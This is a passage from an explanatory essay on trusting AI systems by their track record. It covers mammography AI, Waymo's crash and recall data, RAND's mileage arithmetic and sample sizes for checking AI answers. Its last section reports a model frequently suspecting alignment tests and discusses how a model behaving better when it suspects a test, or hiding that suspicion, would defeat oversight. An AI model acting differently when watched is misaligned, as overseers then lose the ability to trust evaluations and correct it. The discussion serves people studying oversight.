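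The task itself partly explains the drop. BI-RADS has several neighbouring categories, and a reader torn between two may reasonably let a suggestion decide. Whether readers miss a cancer altogether is a cleaner test, and a later experiment in *Radiology* found a similar effect. Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at those images for less time, so they seem to have searched less carefully and not just changed their minds.

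In routine screening, radiologists can also trust AI too little. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a large European trial in which radiologists recalled fewer of the women flagged by AI than of those flagged by a colleague. The researchers thought that radiologists might have missed some cancers as a result. MASAI's interval cancer count includes the harm from both too much trust and too little.

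### When the scanner changes

A threshold that worked in a trial may not work in the next hospital, or in the same hospital a year later. Researchers ran a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 past screenings from a Scottish screening service. Its AUROC for telling women with cancer from the rest was 0.95. But at the threshold the manufacturer had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

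Mia had not previously been evaluated on that model of scanner. The manufacturer used some of the local cases to set a new threshold, which exposed a second problem. On four of the scanners, the share of women Mia would recall jumped partway through the period, from 8–13% a month to 24–39%. Each jump coincided with an update to the scanner's software. Mia had not changed, and the human first readers' recall rate stayed about the same.

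Using a separate threshold for each version of the scanner software, 0.27 before the update and 0.43 after it, brought recalls down to 13.0% while Mia caught 91.4% of the cancers that the service had found. There was little wrong with Mia's ranking, but the update had shifted the scores upward, so the same score no longer meant the same level of suspicion.

A screening service can spot such a shift before any diagnoses come in, because the share of mammograms above the threshold changes at once. Setting a new threshold takes longer because it requires enough cancer cases. At the Scottish service's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 screenings, collecting 100 cancers under the new software would take about 12,500 screenings. The researchers had to supply the manufacturer with 35 extra cancer cases to get a stable figure.

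Trial results also may not hold once the AI is updated. In Norwegian screening data, Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more cancers to two readers, but the trial tested version 1.7 with radiologists who had learned what its scores meant.

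A new population can have the same effect. The AI that CoDoC used in Britain was less accurate on women from an American screening centre. After Dvijotham and colleagues refitted CoDoC on local cases, the combination of AI and radiologists again did better than either alone, so CoDoC needed a track record from the place where it was used.

### What the EU requires providers to disclose

A hospital that buys such a system needs to know how accurate it is and where that figure came from. The European Union's AI Act, which counts many AI medical devices as high-risk, makes the provider responsible for supplying this information. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires them to include known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for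 particular groups of people. An update to scanner software seems to be a foreseeable circumstance.

These figures describe the system as a whole, so they amount to a track record. The Act does not require a provider to state how confident the system is in a single case. If a system displays a score, the instructions must, where applicable, help users interpret it, but the provider need not show that the score is calibrated or publish its AUROC. A provider could comply by stating the whole system's sensitivity and specificity, but a radiologist could not use those figures to decide which of today's mammograms need a second look.

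None of this binds makers of mammography software yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists its main effects as postponing the high-risk obligations, banning some uses of AI and simplifying paperwork for smaller companies. For AI in regulated products, the obligations now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Machinery makers won an exemption from the direct rules, but medical devices stayed under them, which DIGITALEUROPE, an industry group, regretted in *AI omnibus* (2026).

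That could change before 2028. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the European Parliament's health committee has approved its version of a reform of medical-device law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, warned in December 2026 that exempting devices from the AI Act as part of that reform could create new risks for patients.

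## Driverless cars and what a clean record proves about rare failures

In the Swedish screening trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has nobody at the wheel to correct a mistake, though its cars can request information from a remote human agent in unusual situations. Waymo gives passengers no confidence estimate for their trip, so they have to rely on the company's track record.

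Waymo had to remove the driver before it could start collecting that record, because a person at the wheel would have prevented some of the crashes. The record therefore could not have justified the first driverless trip, though it can justify later ones. Waymo says it approves each software release on other evidence, such as tests of driving behaviour against set criteria, and then uses crash data to check whether its approvals were sound. Overseers of AI answers are better placed because they can mark thousands of answers right or wrong before acting on any.

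### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, worked out how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the same reasoning as the rule of three. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts, their target was a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. If the cars have no fatal crashes at all, the distance needed is

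$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before the public used them.

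Those 275 million miles would only show that the cars are no worse than people. To show a 20% improvement, RAND's estimate was 5 billion miles, as *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports. A short calculation gives the same figure. Let $m$ be the number of deaths expected at the human rate. A fleet that is 20% safer would have about $0.8m$ deaths, with a typical chance variation of $\sqrt{0.8m}$. For 95% confidence, the shortfall of $0.2m$ has to be at least 1.645 times that variation:

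$$0.2m\ge1.645\sqrt{0.8m}\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\ge 54$$

With people driving, 54 deaths would occur in about 5 billion miles. A larger improvement takes less driving to demonstrate, but the approximation behind this formula is inaccurate when there are few deaths, so *Automated Driving System Safety* proposes a different method for records with ten or fewer fatal crashes.

### What Waymo's 271 million miles show

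By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. The company compares their number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
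|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Luck can't explain the injury figures, because with 183 crashes, chance would move the 82% reduction by only about three percentage points either way. Three serious crashes are also few enough to indicate a reduction of at least 85%, if the expected number of such crashes is right.

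The expected number comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. Crash rates also differ between neighbourhoods, so they gave more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these never reach the police, whereas Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, which suggests the result doesn't depend on the correction.

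The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person. They also combine different situations. Waymo's injury crash rate was 96% below the human rate at intersections, but only 48% below it for rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. But in Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both results can be right, because the Institute also counted less serious crashes and its data end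 in 2024.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At RAND's national rate, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles. Waymo counts fatal crashes with serious injuries rather than reporting them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The three crashes in the last row might therefore include no deaths or several. If there were none, the record would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The national rate is only a rough guide, because it includes freeways and country roads.

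Waymo's researchers also gathered evidence about deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused these crashes, so the simulations can't show how often the software will make mistakes that people rarely make.

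### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Federal records show that Waymo's cars had driven into closed highway construction areas 13 times by spring 2026, six times in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" signs closing the ramps and drove past them. If a car doesn't recognize a closure, the closure won't prompt it to contact its remote human agent.

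Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. On 16 June it began updating the software so that it would detect and avoid construction zones, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides resumed on 29 July.

In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways from 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Within a week, Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving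 in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo then filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the other recall followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. It had no final fix in late November, so the cars were staying off freeways.

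These failures could not have shown up in the 82% figure, because the comparison counts only crashes and leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little to compare. The entries into closed lanes caused no reported collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This is weak reassurance, because 11 independent entries without a collision are compatible with a collision chance as high as 24% per entry. Three cars entered the same closure, so there were probably fewer than 11 independent entries.

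The average was still a good reason to let the cars keep driving on city streets, and California's order allowed that. The state in effect accepted the system in one condition and rejected it in another without needing a confidence score from the cars, but it could do so only after the failures had shown which condition mattered.

### The assumptions behind any record

RAND's calculation treats every mile as an independent test with the same chance of a fatal crash. The blog Driverless Future objects that real accidents needn't follow this model. Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, defends RAND's conclusion for anyone who has no other evidence of safety, but notes that it holds only if the system and the way it is used stay the same (Strigini, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025).

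The independence assumption is weaker for driverless cars because a whole fleet runs the same software. If one car misreads a closure, the next car to arrive may well do the same, as happened near Burlingame. Conditions change too. Waymo says its current cities get no appreciable snowfall, so 271 million miles provide no direct evidence about driving in snow.

An AI that answers questions or reviews documents raises the same problems. Suppose an overseer wants 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 10,000 accepted answers is wrong. The table shows how many answers someone would have to check.

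| Situation | Answers to check |
|---|---|
| No errors found, cases independent, checkers notice every error | 30,000 |
| The same, but checkers find one error | 47,400 |
| No errors found, but checkers notice only 80% of errors | 37,400 |
| No errors found, but checkers notice only half of errors | 59,900 |
| No errors found, but answers come from documents of 100 answers each, with a correlation of 0.1 | about 327,000 |
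| No errors found, and the limit must also hold for a type of case that makes up 1% of the total | 3 million |

At ten minutes each, 30,000 checks would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time.

The row on documents uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If answers come in groups of $k$ and the correlation between errors in the same group is $\rho$, the number of checks has to grow by a factor of roughly

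$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

With 100 answers per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 10.9. Checking a few answers from each of many documents is therefore much better than checking every answer in a few documents.

The last row is the closest to Waymo's problem with closed lanes. Among 30,000 randomly chosen answers, about 300 will belong to the rare type. If all 300 are right, the error rate for that type could still be 1%, a hundred times the limit. An overseer who knows about the type can check 30,000 examples of it without also checking 3 million ordinary cases, but this isn't possible for a type nobody has thought of.

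The rows on missed errors assume that checkers fail at random. If they share the AI's misconceptions, as the reviewers in the routing studies often did, they may miss nearly every error of a certain kind, and more checking won't help. Crashes are hard to overlook, and the law requires companies to report them, but an error in an accepted legal summary may never be noticed.

### Whether a new version inherits the record

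Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each release, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining them is a reasonable way to measure how the service has affected road safety so far, but a passenger wants to know how safe the current version is.

Software updates don't always fix the faults they target. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had already received the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. Yet Claims Journal reports that the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the update had worked, and that most of the violations had happened after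 Waymo said it was in place. The June update for construction zones didn't prevent the November incidents either. The cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering any to show that such an update had reduced wrong entries to fewer than one in 1,000 closures.

Starting from nothing with every release would be too strict, since most updates leave most of a system's abilities alone. Suppose an AI reviewer has a long, nearly perfect record, and the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the latest update introduced a fault affecting 1 answer in 1,000. On average, this possibility adds 0.5 errors per 10,000 answers, which uses up half of the limit in the table before anyone has checked a single new answer. The new version would get through 3,000 checks without an error about 5% of the time if it had the fault, and nearly always if it did not. After 3,000 clean checks, the chance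 that the fault is there falls to

$$\frac{0.05\times0.05}{0.05\times0.05+0.95}\approx0.26\%$$

and its average contribution drops to about 0.03 errors per 10,000. The old record has made 3,000 checks do the work of many more. But the saving depends on the 5%, and on any new fault being common enough for 3,000 checks to find. For a completely retrained model, nobody has much basis for choosing such a number. An overseer who makes 200 checks a day would need 150 days to reach 30,000, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

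### When a system suspects a test

Relying on a record built from tests also means assuming that the system behaves the same way in use. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

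A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. But suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of an overseer's 30,000 test cases and behaved better in those cases. Only the other 1,200 would be evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If all 1,200 were free of errors, the error rate in use could still be as high as 1 in 400. Bringing that limit back down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 750,000 tests. The overseer might not even be able to identify the 1,200, because a model may not mention every suspicion in its written output.

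Stated confidence can't fill this gap, because it is another output of the same model and the test may influence it too. Recalibrating it against the test results wouldn't help, because those results might not hold in use. Asking the model whether it behaves differently under test would produce another answer that might be unreliable. A score computed from the model's activations doesn't depend on what the model writes, but if researchers fitted it to test cases, it could also be unreliable in use.

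Waymo's crash record largely avoids this problem because it comes from ordinary trips. An overseer can similarly check a random sample of real work after the AI has finished it, provided nothing in a task reveals whether it will be checked. But the sample will contain only situations that have already come up. If a model would misbehave only with access to something valuable, such as a company's payment system, a sample of its work from before it had that access would give no warning.
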